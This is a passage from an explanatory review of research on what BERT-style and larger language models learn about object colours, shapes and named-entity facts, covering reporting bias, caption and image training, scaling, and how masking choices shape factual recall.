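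The same thing happened with adjectives. Yang and colleagues reused Apidianaki and Garí Soler's 509 nouns and had the models rank only the 209 adjectives that occur in the human lists. With "most … are [MASK]", BERT-large now ranked a listed property first for 27.3% of the nouns and in the top five for 60.3%. Ranking the adjectives by how often each directly precedes the noun in a large collection of text gave 23.4% and 65.2%, which is worse than BERT-large for first place but better for the top five.

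Even when a model's answers are all properties, they may not be about the object. RoBERTa-large gave the same top five answers in the same order for mittens and penguins: "male", "healthy", "white", "black" and "small".

How much a candidate set helps depends on how much the template left open. Weir and colleagues scored their prompts by average precision, which is 1 if all the properties that people listed come before every other word and falls towards 0 as they sink down the ranking. They computed it once for a vocabulary of about 21,000 words and once for only the words that people had used in sentences of the same form:

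| Average precision | BERT-large, open | BERT-large, restricted | RoBERTa-large, open | RoBERTa-large, restricted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "is" | 0.080 | 0.132 | 0.190 | 0.212 |
| "has" | 0.043 | 0.138 | 0.317 | 0.367 |
| "made of" | 0.328 | 0.339 | 0.503 | 0.533 |

For BERT-large, the restriction triples the score on "has", where the model had been filling the blank with past participles. It barely changes the score on "made of", where the wording already makes clear that the answer is a material. Errors on "is" and "has" remain large, so unclear questions explain only part of the low scores. RoBERTa-large gains less on "has", which is consistent with its better answers in the motorcycle example.

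A restricted score alone doesn't show whether a model would have answered the question without help. *Large-scale cloze evaluation reveals that token prediction tasks are neither lexically nor semantically aligned* (2024) instead compared models' sentence endings with those of people who had completed the same sentences, and found that the models' endings differed from people's in both wording and meaning. For colour tests, an easier check would be to publish the formula's denominator alongside the accuracy, since the model has to compute the probabilities in it anyway.

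## Why the colours are wrong: what texts leave unsaid

RoBERTa-large completes "It is commonly known that most bananas have the color [MASK]" with "green". The model gives a colour, as the prompt requires, but the wrong one. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) points out that the mistake matches what people write. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) reports that "green banana" is 332% more frequent than "yellow banana" in the books Google has scanned.

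### Why people rarely write "yellow banana"

In 1975 the philosopher Paul Grice described the maxim of quantity, a rule that speakers usually follow by giving as much information as the listener needs and no more. Most listeners assume that a banana is yellow, so calling it yellow adds nothing, but they learn from "green" that it isn't ripe.

Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013), call the result reporting bias, the gap between how often something is true and how often people write it down. In about a trillion words of web text from around 2006, they found "murdered" 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. The phrase "was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". People leave out what everyone knows, and they prefer to write about what they find interesting, such as murder.

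Sometimes the more common colour is also mentioned more often. "Brown hair" appears more often than "red hair" in the same text (about 595,000 times against 383,000), although red hair still gets far more mentions than its share of the population would suggest. Reporting bias therefore makes counts unreliable but doesn't always reverse them, so picking the colour with fewer mentions doesn't correct for it.

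Texts also reveal obvious facts indirectly. Gordon and Van Durme give the example "Both my legs hurt", which implies that people normally have two legs. "The tree had no branches" would be a strange thing to write if trees usually had none. Counting pairs of words misses such clues, but a network that processes whole sentences might pick them up. So a model might still learn the colour of a banana from text despite reporting bias, if it can use clues that counting misses.

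### From counts to colours

Paik and colleagues turned counts into a colour distribution for each object. If $n_c$ is the number of times the colour word $c$ comes before the object's name, then

$$\text{share of } c = \frac{n_c}{n_{\text{black}} + n_{\text{blue}} + \dots + n_{\text{yellow}}}$$

where the sum covers eleven basic colours.

Suppose that "banana" occurs 10,000 times in some collection of text, and that 400 of these mentions include a colour. The numbers in this table are invented, though the ratio of green to yellow is close to the real one:

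| Colour | Count before "banana" | Share according to the formula | Share of actual bananas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Green | 260 | 65% | 15% |
| Yellow | 60 | 15% | 75% |
| Brown | 48 | 12% | 9% |
| Red | 32 | 8% | 1% |

The formula gives green 260/400, or 65%. It leaves out the other 9,600 mentions, although most of those bananas are presumably yellow. In this example, green bananas are a fifth as common as yellow ones, but "green banana" occurs 4.3 times as often as "yellow banana". Writers must therefore be about 22 times as likely to mention a banana's colour when it is green as when it is yellow.

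The real counts fit Grice's explanation. In Google's data, writers name a colour in 5.6% of mentions of things with one typical colour, such as carrots. The figure rises to 9.7% for things with a few typical colours, such as apples, and to 20.3% for things that come in any colour, such as shirts.

### What image captions teach BERT

Norlund and colleagues asked their colour questions about 109 things with a well-known colour, a set they call Memory Colors. They included only things for which at least eight of eleven people had chosen the same colour, and for 60 of the 109 all eleven had agreed. They then continued BERT's mask-filling training on 4.7 million captions and short questions about images, without giving it the images themselves:

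| Answers from | Accuracy (%) | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always "white" | 22.9 | – |
| BERT-base | 25.2 | 10.2 |
| BERT-base after training on captions, except those naming both an object and a colour from the test | 46.0 | 8.3 |
| BERT-base after training on all captions | 72.4 | 11.2 |
| People | 93.7 | 5.1 |

For the models, the standard deviation measures how much the score varies between the 13 wordings of the question. BERT-base scores 2.3 points higher than a baseline that always answers "white". This lead is small compared with the variation between wordings, so BERT-base does hardly better on this test than a model that ignores the object.

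Training BERT on captions nearly triples its score. People who caption pictures describe what they see, often including colours they would leave out elsewhere. Only about 6% of the captions name both an object and a colour from the test, but removing them lowers the score by 26 points, more than half of the gain. BERT can therefore learn typical colours from text if the text mentions them.

The score still rises by 21 points without those captions, which is harder to explain. Norlund and colleagues suggest two possibilities. BERT may have learned some colours indirectly, for example from captions that use a synonym for the object. Or it may have stored them during its original training and needed the captions only to make them accessible.

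The first explanation has some support, because the filter looked for the exact words in the test and their stems. The test uses the spellings "grey" and "yoghurt", so captions with the American spellings, such as "gray elephant" or "white yogurt", would have passed through. Several of the test's objects are grey, so this could account for a few points.

The second explanation also has some support. About 30% of the training texts are questions about images followed by their answers, so BERT was also trained on questions similar in form to the test's. Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*. They trained only the prompt and left the network unchanged, much as OptiPrompt does. This raised BERT-base's accuracy on their own colour test from 11.7% to 47.4%. The training can't have added information to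 the network, but it could have added some to the prompt. As with OptiPrompt on LAMA, some of the gain may come from the prompt making common answers more likely.

If the second explanation is even partly right, the original 25.2% understates how much BERT has stored about colours. Some of the errors would then come from questions that fail to bring out what the model has learned, so reporting bias couldn't be the only cause.

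### Do models follow the text or the world?

Comparing a model with both the world and text requires an answer key that doesn't come from text. Paik and colleagues built one called CoDa (the Color Dataset). Crowd workers in the United States rated how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averaged ratings give each object a distribution over the colours, with yellow getting 73% for a lemon. Of the objects, 198 have a single typical colour, 208 have a few, and 115 can have almost any.

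The team tested RoBERTa, ALBERT and GPT-2, but not BERT. For each object, they used whichever template produced the ranking closest to the human one. This gave the models a considerable advantage, because choosing templates this way requires already knowing the human ranking.

Even so, for objects with one typical colour, the models did no better than picking the colour that most often precedes the object's name in Google Books. That method is right for 43.9% of these objects, while RoBERTa-large ranked the right colour first for 42.9% and the best GPT-2 model for 40.4%. The same method is right for 25.3% when it uses Wikipedia, which is much smaller.

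Paik and colleagues also measured how well the models' full rankings of the colours agree with each source, using the average of two rank correlations (multiplied by 100). For single-colour objects, the agreement was 40 with people and 63 with Google's counts. This is their main evidence that the models learned the colours people write about instead of the colours things have.

The gap between 40 and 63 is large, but some of it may have little to do with the objects themselves. "Black" and "white" are more common in English than "purple", and both the counts and the models' predictions probably reflect this whatever the object is, which would raise the agreement between them. The correlations also depend on the order of all eleven colours, ten of which hardly matter for a lemon. Comparing top choices avoids this second problem and supports the more modest conclusion that RoBERTa's answers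 are about as accurate as plain counts.

Paik and colleagues also argue that reporting bias most affects models' answers about single-colour objects, because writers have the least reason to mention their colour. The evidence for this is weaker. The models' average agreement with people is 40.1 for single-colour objects, 42.2 for those with a few colours and 42.9 for the rest. The standard deviation across objects within each group is more than 20, so differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance.

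Zhang and colleagues tested BERT and found that its predictions agreed better with colours collected from Wikipedia than with CoDa. The difference was larger than for the image-trained models in the same comparison. They also show how Wikipedia can mislead. The colour it most often links to penguins is blue, because the blue penguin is a species with its own article.

The choice of text makes a large difference here too. Zhang and colleagues found that an object's most common colour in Wikipedia matched people's choice for 35.5% of CoDa's single-colour objects. The figure was 80.2% for Visual Genome, a collection of images that people have labelled in detail.

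More training on ordinary text can make a model's colour predictions match the text more often without making them more accurate about real objects. *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?* (Shwartz and Choi, 2020) collected Wikipedia sentences in which a colour describes a noun and masked the colour. BERT-large predicted the original colour in 56.4% of 10,000 test sentences, compared with 35.8% for always choosing each noun's most frequent colour. After further training on over a million such sentences, BERT-large reached 70.1%.

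That is a clear improvement at predicting what Wikipedia's authors wrote. But in one of Shwartz and Choi's prompts, the models had to fill in the colour in "The [MASK] banana is tasty". Before the extra training, neither BERT-large nor RoBERTa-large had green or yellow among its top three answers. Afterwards both ranked green first. As Shwartz and Choi acknowledge, their answer key has the same bias as the training text, and it includes oddities such as a "blue cat".

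They suggest that models also get colours wrong because they confuse words that occur in similar sentences. Red, black and green all appear before the names of things, so a model can learn that a banana has a colour without learning which one. This would explain the answers before the extra training better than reporting bias does, since a model that followed the counts would have answered green from the start.

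### Shape, material and size

People also rarely write down shapes and materials. Zhang and colleagues used Visual Genome's labels to build a test called ViComTe (Visual Commonsense Tests), which covers both, as well as colour and size. They compared BERT with Oscar, a model based on BERT that was trained on images and their captions. At test time both models received only text. The table gives the percentage of first choices that were right, with hand-written templates and with trained prompts:

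| Property | Possible answers | BERT-base, hand-written | BERT-base, trained | Oscar-base, hand-written | Oscar-base, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 12 | 11.7 | 47.4 | 24.0 | 67.9 |
| Shape | 12 | 6.7 | 76.1 | 53.0 | 81.3 |
| Material | 18 | 30.0 | 45.2 | 43.3 | 66.2 |

With hand-written templates, BERT-base scores 6.7% on shape, below the 8.3% expected from random guessing. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to reporting bias, and they found that Wikipedia mentions shapes less often than colours or materials. But the same network scores 76.1% with a trained prompt, which would be surprising if its training text had left it without the information. The poor wording of the hand-written templates probably explains much of the low score. One reads "[S] has shape [O]", and few people would write "an egg has shape oval". However, the trained prompt may have learned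 which shapes are common, so 76.1% probably overstates what BERT has stored about individual objects.

The usual template for material, "[S] is made of [O]", is ordinary English, and BERT-base starts from a higher score. After prompt training, Oscar still leads by about 20 points on colour and material, but its lead on shape shrinks to 5.

Size is tested differently, with sentences that compare two things, such as "a book is smaller than an elephant". Zhang and colleagues sorted nouns into five sizes, from tiny (a pill) to huge (a mountain), and checked whether the model put the larger and smaller nouns on the correct sides of the comparison. BERT-base scored 80.0% with "is larger than" and 67.1% with "is smaller than". Oscar-base scored 79.5% and 67.7%, so training on images made practically no difference. Training the prompts lowered all four scores by about ten points. Ordinary text may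 contain enough clues about size, since people write about putting books on tables and climbing mountains even if they seldom compare sizes directly.

### Whether seeing pictures helps

If texts leave out the obvious, training on pictures might help, since a photograph of a banana shows its colour even if nobody mentions it. This is hard to test because image-trained models usually learn from captions too, and training on captions alone already helps BERT a great deal.

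Norlund and colleagues designed their caption filter to separate the two. They trained a version of BERT, called CLIP-BERT, on the same captions together with the images. The images went through CLIP, an existing pair of networks, one for images and one for text, which give a picture and its caption similar vectors. These are the scores on Memory Colors:

| Accuracy (%) | Filtered captions | All captions |
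| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base, captions only | 46.0 | 72.4 |
| CLIP-BERT, asked in text only | 54.1 | 74.4 |
| CLIP-BERT, with an image vector predicted from the question | 73.3 | 87.0 |
| CLIP-BERT, with a picture of the object | 78.5 | 87.6 |

When the question is in text only, training on the images adds 8 points with filtered captions but only 2 with all captions. So the images supply some colours that the captions leave out, but they help little when the captions already name them.

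The third row shows a much larger gain. Here CLIP's text network turns the question into a substitute for an image vector, a step Norlund and colleagues compare to imagining the object. But CLIP had already been trained on a huge number of unfiltered web captions. Its text network may have learned that bananas are yellow from the words "yellow banana", so the gain may not come from pictures.

Hagström and Johansson compared four image-trained models with BERT models trained only on the text from the same collections. The version of CLIP-BERT that predicts an image vector did best on Memory Colors, but a text-only BERT came second, ahead of the image-trained LXMERT and VisualBERT. On a broader test with 6,541 visual properties, neither kind of model was clearly better. The image-trained models were tested without their usual image input, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Hagström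 came to the same general conclusion in a later thesis, *Natural Language Processing in Context* (2023), that the image-trained models did not outperform their text-only counterparts.

*Is BERT Blind?* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. *Is BERT Blind?* compares BERT with the text networks of CLIP, its open-source counterpart OpenCLIP, and FLAVA, another image-trained model. It uses two short lists for colour (52 words, and 15 fruits and vegetables) and a list of 109 things that are round, rectangular or triangular. Each model gets its best prompt:

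| Accuracy (%) | Colour, 52 words | Colour, fruit and vegetables | Shape |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 35.3 | 40.0 | 55.9 |
| BERT-large | 49.0 | 46.7 | 58.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 47.1 | 40.0 | 43.1 |
| CLIP | 84.3 | 80.0 | 79.8 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.1 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| FLAVA | 88.2 | 80.0 | 79.8 |

The image-trained networks do far better, although CLIP's network has only 63 million parameters and BERT-large has 340 million. They aren't better at language in general. When choosing the missing verb in sentences from children's books, BERT-large picked the right one of ten options 91% of the time, and CLIP did so 13% of the time.

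The two results can both be right because they compare image-trained models with different text-only models. BERT and RoBERTa had not been trained on large caption collections, while Hagström and Johansson's strongest text-only models had. The paper argues that the wording of captions can't be the main reason for the gap, because an analysis of OpenCLIP's training captions found reporting bias there too. But biased captions can still help. Training on Norlund's captions without any pictures raised BERT-base's score by 47 points, so a caption-trained BERT would have been a fairer comparison.

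Zhang and colleagues included such a model, a BERT trained from scratch on Oscar's captions. Its colour predictions agreed better with people's than ordinary BERT's did, and those of Oscar, which was also trained on the images, agreed better still. The researchers concluded that both the captions and the images matter. That seems the most reasonable reading of all these experiments, and the captions seem to explain much of the improvement that people might otherwise attribute to the images.

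### Much larger models trained on text

Paik and colleagues concluded that training on text alone inherently limits what a model can learn. In their view, more text would not help, because people leave out the obvious wherever they write. Their title alludes to a thought experiment in which an octopus learns a human language by listening in on messages, without ever seeing the things they describe.

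Liu and colleagues tested this with much larger models trained only on text. They used one fixed prompt, "It is known that most [objects] have the color", and in some tests put five completed examples in front. These are the results for CoDa's single-colour objects, where counting in Google's books scores 43.9%:

| Model | Parameters | No examples (%) | Five examples (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
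| GPT-3 Ada | about 350 million | 20.2 | 19.7 |
| GPT-3 Curie | about 6.7 billion | 39.9 | 53.5 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | about 175 billion | 71.2 | 82.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8 | 53.0 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4 | 73.2 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0 | 80.8 |

The two largest models get about four in five right, nearly twice the share reached by counting. This may be an underestimate. Liu and colleagues examined ten errors by the largest PaLM model and found only one clear mistake, a red picnic basket. The others included yellow mangoes, grey kangaroos and white sinks, which differ from the answer key but are reasonable.

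The largest models' rankings also agree more with people's rankings than with text counts. Over all 521 objects, the largest PaLM model, given five examples, has a rank correlation of 66 with people and 60 with Google's counts. The smaller models that Paik and colleagues tested correlated much less with people than with the counts.

These results refute the strong version of the claim that models can't learn typical colours from text, but they don't explain how the large models learned them. Liu and colleagues point out that counts of neighbouring words miss colours mentioned several sentences away from the object, and large models may be better at remembering longer passages. The models may also have learned how words such as "most" change the answer. Across all 521 objects, GPT-3 Davinci named the typical colour 55.5% of the time when the prompt used "most", 27.3% with "some" and 14.0%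 with "no". This makes it less likely that the model just returns the colour it associates most strongly with the object.

Size alone may not have made the difference, because Davinci's training data ran until June 2021 and the smaller GPT-3 models' data only until October 2019. The PaLM models are a cleaner comparison, and they improve steadily with size. Davinci probably didn't memorize the test itself, since CoDa came out in October 2021.

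The result gives little reason for optimism about BERT-style models, which are hundreds of times smaller. With the same fixed prompt, RoBERTa-large named the typical colour of only 7.3% of the 521 objects, which is worse than random guessing. With five examples, it named 15.4%. It had reached 37.6% when the best template was chosen for each object, so some of its failure comes from the prompt, as with BERT's shapes. But even 37.6% is barely better than the 36.3% achieved by counting.

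ModernBERT would be a useful test because it is close to BERT in size but was trained on hundreds of times as much text. If it did much better on CoDa, that would suggest that the amount of text matters more than the number of parameters. If it did no better, small networks might be unable to retain the scattered clues that large ones can use.

Newer research suggests that success with colours may not extend to everything people leave unsaid. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) finds that caption writers systematically omit some types of information, and that models trained on images and captions perform poorly on reasoning that requires it. The writers included more of this information when their instructions were changed. Colour is easier because people do mention it when they describe a picture.

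## What the pretraining text and the masking teach

People often write down where a composer was born, though they rarely write that bananas are yellow. Each fact in the T-REx part of LAMA comes with a Wikipedia sentence that supposedly expresses it, and Wikipedia makes up about three-quarters of BERT's training text. BERT-large still gets two-thirds of these facts wrong. Missing sentences therefore explain few of the errors about named entities. More depends on how often the text repeats a fact, which words surround it, and which of those words are masked during training.

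### Frequent answers and frequent pairs

Petroni and colleagues found that BERT-large's accuracy on T-REx rises with the frequency of the object in the training text, but not with that of the subject. Accuracy also rises with the similarity between the word vectors of the subject and object. BERT's original training text wasn't available, so they counted frequencies in a version they rebuilt from the same sources.

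If BERT looks facts up, it is odd that its accuracy doesn't correlate with how often the subject appears in the pretraining text, since a text that mentions Conti more often should contain more about Conti. Perhaps most of the extra mentions don't state the fact in question. Or perhaps many correct answers are guesses. A model that favours "London" after "was born in" will be right about people born in London, however rarely the pretraining text mentions them. A correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

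The direct test would be to change the counts in the training text, train the model again and see whether its answers change. That was too expensive in 2022, so Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, estimated the effects from existing models. They considered three habits a model might have:

- repeating the object of a sentence it has seen word for word (exact match)
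- giving the object that occurs most often with the template, whatever the subject
- giving the object that occurs most often with the subject, whatever the template

They drew a causal graph, a diagram of what they assumed to influence what. Facts in the world affect how often a subject and an object appear together, these counts and the available phrasings affect which sentences people write, the sentences make up the training text, and the text shapes the model. The graph shows which other variables to hold constant. For the third habit, the calculation is

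$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_c P(Y \mid X, C=c)\,P(C=c)$$

Here $X$ is whether an object is the one that appears most often with the subject, $Y$ is whether the model answers with that object, and $C$ is the number of sentences that contain both the subject and the object, sorted into five ranges. The notation $do(X)$ means setting $X$ rather than observing it. The effect is the difference between the results for $X=1$ and $X=0$.

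In their example, "Safari", the name of Apple's web browser, appears in 269 sentences with "Apple" and 256 with "Google". The two counts fall in the same range, but Apple is the one that appears with Safari most often. To test whether a model ignores the relation, the team also wrote 194 "anti-patterns", which call for the same type of answer but express a different relation. After "Safari was sold to", the model in their example switches from Apple to Boeing, so the change in wording affected its answer, but it still answers France after "Paris is not the capital of".

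The table gives the effects in percentage points:

| Model | Exact match | Most frequent with the template | Most frequent with the subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 retrained copies of BERT-base, average | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT, four sizes | 4.2 to 6.3 | 3.1 to 8.2 | 14.0 to 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained on BERT's text | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

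When an object is the one that appears most often with the subject, the chance that BERT gives it as the answer rises by almost 20 percentage points. The 25 copies of BERT differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data, and their results vary little, so the effect is not an accident of one training run. Networks with random weights show effects close to zero, and a system that always gave the recorded answer would score 0.2 in the last column.

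RoBERTa relies more on the template than on the subject. Elazar and colleagues suspect this is because its training has no task that relates one sentence to another, but they trained only one such model.

The researchers saved the RoBERTa model after each of its 83 passes over the text. Both co-occurrence effects settled after about 20 passes, while the exact-match effect stayed near zero for 30 passes and then rose slowly to 5.4. Accuracy on LAMA stayed around 22% despite this late rise in verbatim memory.

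The averages hide large differences between relations. In the BERT-base copies, the effect of the subject's most frequent companion is 57.7 points for manufacturers and 57.6 for capitals, but 1.9 for birthplaces. The city mentioned most often with a person is often where they worked, so predicting that city would rarely give the birthplace anyway. For birthplaces, the model probably relies more on the form of the name, as it seems to for Conti.

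The figure for manufacturers also exposes a weakness in the method, which assumes that the graph contains every variable that influences both the counts and the answer. The graph has no variable for the form of the name. A name such as "Fiat Multipla" contains the answer, so Fiat is also the manufacturer that appears with it most often. Some of the 57.7 points may therefore come from the name itself rather than from any count. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that such hidden variables could bias their estimates, and they left the usual checks to future work.

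### Which words the model uses

In *How Pre-trained Language Models Capture Factual Knowledge?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) took 4.8 million Wikipedia sentences that state a fact and hid the object, then some of the other words. One sentence gives the dates of "Columbus", an "Italian explorer", and the model has to restore the date he died. The words that determine this date are "Columbus" and "died". The nearest words are "died" and "was". The words most strongly associated with the date, judging by how often they occur with it in Wikipedia, are "Columbus" and "explorer".

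They hid the same number of words in each case, about four out of 23 on average. The table shows how often the models still restored the object:

| Also hidden (accuracy, %) | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large | SpanBERT-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 36.2 | 36.9 | 42.8 | 52.2 |
| Random words | 26.7 | 27.1 | 32.7 | 39.9 |
| Words that determine the fact | 22.1 | 22.1 | 28.3 | 36.9 |
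| Most associated words | 19.7 | 19.0 | 21.2 | 26.8 |
| Nearest words | 2.7 | 2.7 | 9.0 | 16.7 |

Hiding the subject and the relation lowers BERT-large's score by only five points more than hiding random words does. For most of the sentences it restores, the model evidently doesn't need information about who or what the sentence describes.

The near-total loss in the last row overstates the model's weakness. Hiding the nearest words removes grammatical cues, and without "died" or "in" the sentence doesn't show whether the blank needs a date or a place. It also produces a long run of masks, which were rare in BERT's training. SpanBERT, a version of BERT trained on longer hidden stretches, handles these runs best, so part of the loss probably comes from the unfamiliar input.

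Li and colleagues then asked the models for the same facts with ParaRel's templates. Models that had relied more on the fact-determining words in the Wikipedia sentence did better with the templates. Those that had relied more on the nearest words tended to restore the original sentences better but did worse with the templates.

SpanBERT provides an example of each. In a sentence about a district of Kinshasa, it restored the masked name "Kinshasa" with the help of the words that determine it, and it then answered all three templates correctly. In a sentence about Drayton, an English hamlet, it restored "Daventry" without needing any such words. The sentence mentions Daventry twice, so the model could have copied the name from the other mention. For "Drayton is located in [MASK]", it ranked Daventry far from the top.

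### Why a hidden word becomes tied to its neighbours

The training penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the hidden token's probability, explains this preference. If $z$ is the score that the output layer assigns to that token before the softmax, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

where $L$ is the penalty and $p$ is the token's probability. At a probability of 20%, the push to raise the score has a strength of 0.8. At 99%, it has a strength of 0.01. Once some of the visible words make the hidden one nearly certain, the network has almost no reason to learn what the remaining words could have contributed.

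Consider a biography of an invented woman, Anya Forger, who "spent her early years in Bellevue, WA". Suppose that the text covers 100,000 people from 200 cities, so that about 500 of them come from Bellevue, and that four of the cities are in Washington state. The network sees "Bellevue" beside "WA" 500 times for each time it sees either of them in Forger's biography, and it soon learns the pair. After that, these are the situations in which it could still learn something about Forger:

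| Hidden word | Does the network see the other half of the pair? | Probability without using her name | Push that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "WA" | Yes | nearly 100% | nearly 0 |
| "Bellevue" | Yes | 25% | 0.75 |
| "Bellevue" | No | 0.5% | 0.995 |

If training hides 15% of the words independently, the other half of the pair stays visible about 85% of the time. In the first row, the network learns nothing about Forger. In the second, it learns to use her name and "WA" together to choose among Washington's cities. Only the third row trains it to predict the city from her name alone, as a question about her birthplace requires.

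In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography for each. They drew the details at random, so a name gives no hint of the right answer. They trained a BERT-like network to fill in hidden words in the biographies, then trained it to answer questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half. They gave it the right number of masks for each answer.

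The network did well on birth dates and subjects of study but badly on birth cities, universities, employers and places of work. The parts of "Bellevue, WA" or of a university's name predict one another, so the network could restore a masked word from its neighbors without connecting it to the person. It had no such help with the day, month and year of a random date, or with the many subjects of study that are single words. A simple classifier that received only the trained network's representation of the person's name showed much the same pattern, so the missing details were hard to recover from the name this way too.

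Rewriting the biographies did not solve the problem for this network, although using five differently worded biographies for each person instead of one raised a left-to-right network's accuracy from 9.7% to 41%. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that it may be nearly impossible for a masked language model to produce a fact on request unless the answer is a single word or consists of independent words.

That conclusion is too strong for cloze prompts, which they didn't test. LAMA's results show the opposite pattern, with BERT-large getting 16.1% of birthplaces right and 1.4% of birth dates. Real names make birthplaces partly guessable but don't help with dates. Real dates are also scarce. A date that Wikipedia gives once was a target only about six times in BERT's training. When the surrounding words don't help predict a masked word, the network has to use the name, but the name and the word may still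 appear together too rarely for it to learn the link.

### Repetition, exceptions and rules

Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, tested how often a fact must appear in the training text for BERT to learn it. They trained small versions of BERT from scratch on artificial facts, so they had complete control over the training text. In one experiment they generated 800,000 random facts and divided them into 100 groups. Facts in the first group appeared once, those in the second twice, and so on up to 100 times, for a total of about 40 million sentences. The network learned practically none of the facts that appeared fewer than 15 times and about 80% of those that appeared 100 times.

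The threshold of 15 doesn't carry over to BERT, because the network had a single layer and the team had deliberately given it more facts than it could hold. But BERT also has limited space for facts, and it stores frequent ones at the expense of rare ones.

Regular facts are also easier to learn than exceptions. In another experiment, Kassner and colleagues sorted the invented subjects into groups that shared most of their properties, then added exceptions. When each fact appeared once, the network learned all the regular facts but only about 80% of the exceptions. When they repeated each exception ten times, the network learned all the exceptions, but its accuracy on the regular facts fell to about 90%.

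Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian name, is an exception in this sense. Examples of the many people whose names match their language reinforce the same pattern, so the network needs little text about any one of them. It needs repeated text about Ceccaldi to overcome that pattern, so the facts that are hardest to guess are also the hardest to store.

A text could leave many facts unstated if the network could infer them. Kassner and colleagues tested six rules by including enough examples to learn each rule and leaving out some of the facts that followed from it. The networks learned over 99.9% of the facts they saw, with these results on the ones they didn't:

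| Rule | Example | Unseen facts right (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle, so Michelle married Barack | 98.4 |
| Equivalence | Birds can fly, so birds are able to fly | 98.3 |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.2 |
| Implication | Dogs are mammals, so dogs have hair | 80.5 |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.5 |
| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep and sheep than snails, so leopards are faster than snails | 0.01 |

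The high score for symmetry is misleading because the network treated every relation as symmetric, including those for which the team had paired subjects and objects at random. When the team added relations that clearly ran in only one direction, the network recognized just 15% of the unseen cases as non-symmetric. Composition requires combining two learned facts. The network managed this only when the subjects fell into groups with shared properties, and its accuracy then reached 76%.

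The published models make similar mistakes. The better of BERT-large and RoBERTa-large predicted that the capital of Canada is Ottawa, but that Ottawa is the capital of Ontario. It also predicted both that Brazil is smaller than Russia and that Russia is smaller than Brazil. For questions about which of two countries is larger, the answers in the two directions contradicted each other in 99 cases and agreed in 54. For questions about shared borders, they agreed in 152 of 154 cases. The agreement on borders may reflect memory more than reasoning, since an encyclopedia article on a country lists its neighbours but not all the countries smaller than it.

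### Choosing which words to hide

If hiding random words wastes much of the training on easy targets, hiding better ones should help. Sadeq, Xu and McAuley (2022), in *InforMask*, chose words according to how strongly they are associated with the words that remain visible. They measured the association with pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log \frac{P(a \mid b)}{P(a)}$$

$P(a)$ is the probability of word $a$, and $P(a \mid b)$ is its probability near word $b$. The value is zero if the two words occur together as often as chance predicts and positive if they do so more often. For each passage, a program tried 30 random ways of hiding 15% of the words and kept the one with the highest total association between hidden and visible words. In a sentence about a duel between Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort, the best single word to hide is "Voldemort". To save time, the team then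 converted these choices into a fixed masking rate for each token. The rate was about 25% for names and below the usual 15% for common words such as "the".

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer on LAMA. All the models in the first group had the same architecture, vocabulary and text:

| Model | Passes over the text | Mean reciprocal rank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Trained by Sadeq and colleagues for comparison** | | |
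| Random words hidden | 3 | 0.549 |
| Random stretches hidden | 3 | 0.495 |
| Stretches of associated words hidden (PMI-Masking) | 3 | 0.522 |
| InforMask | 3 | 0.591 |
| **Fully trained models** | | |
| BERT-base | 40 | 0.553 |
| BERT-large | 40 | 0.585 |
| RoBERTa-large, ten times as much text | 40 | 0.632 |
| InformBERT (InforMask) | 40 | 0.698 |

InformBERT beats BERT-base by 0.145 and scores higher than RoBERTa-large, which is nearly three times its size. But the choice of hidden words can't explain the whole gain, because the team's own model with random masking reached 0.549 after three passes, almost as high as BERT-base after forty. Something else in their set-up, perhaps the larger vocabulary, must have helped. The fair comparison is within the first group, where InforMask gains 0.042.

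These scores are also not comparable with the P@1 figures for LAMA's templates. Some of the questions Sadeq and colleagues print are ordinary sentences, such as one in which a woman "died at her home in [M], Arizona". The visible state narrows the answer, just as "WA" does for Bellevue. InforMask favours masking words that have strong associates nearby, whether or not those associates include the subject. InformBERT may therefore have improved more at restoring sentences than at answering short questions, which is the distinction Li and colleagues found.

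Both methods that hide stretches of text did worse than random masking, even though hiding all of "Bellevue, WA" should prevent this shortcut by leaving neither half to reveal the other. Sadeq and colleagues found that PMI-Masking hides one-word names such as "Nairobi" less often than random masking does, because it uses its quota on phrases such as "British Airways". This lowers its score on LAMA, which has only one-token answers and so can't measure whether the model learned longer names better. Three training passes may also be too few for the harder task of predicting whole phrases.

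InformBERT, the model trained with InforMask, did much worse than BERT on a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical, probably because it was trained less on predicting small words.

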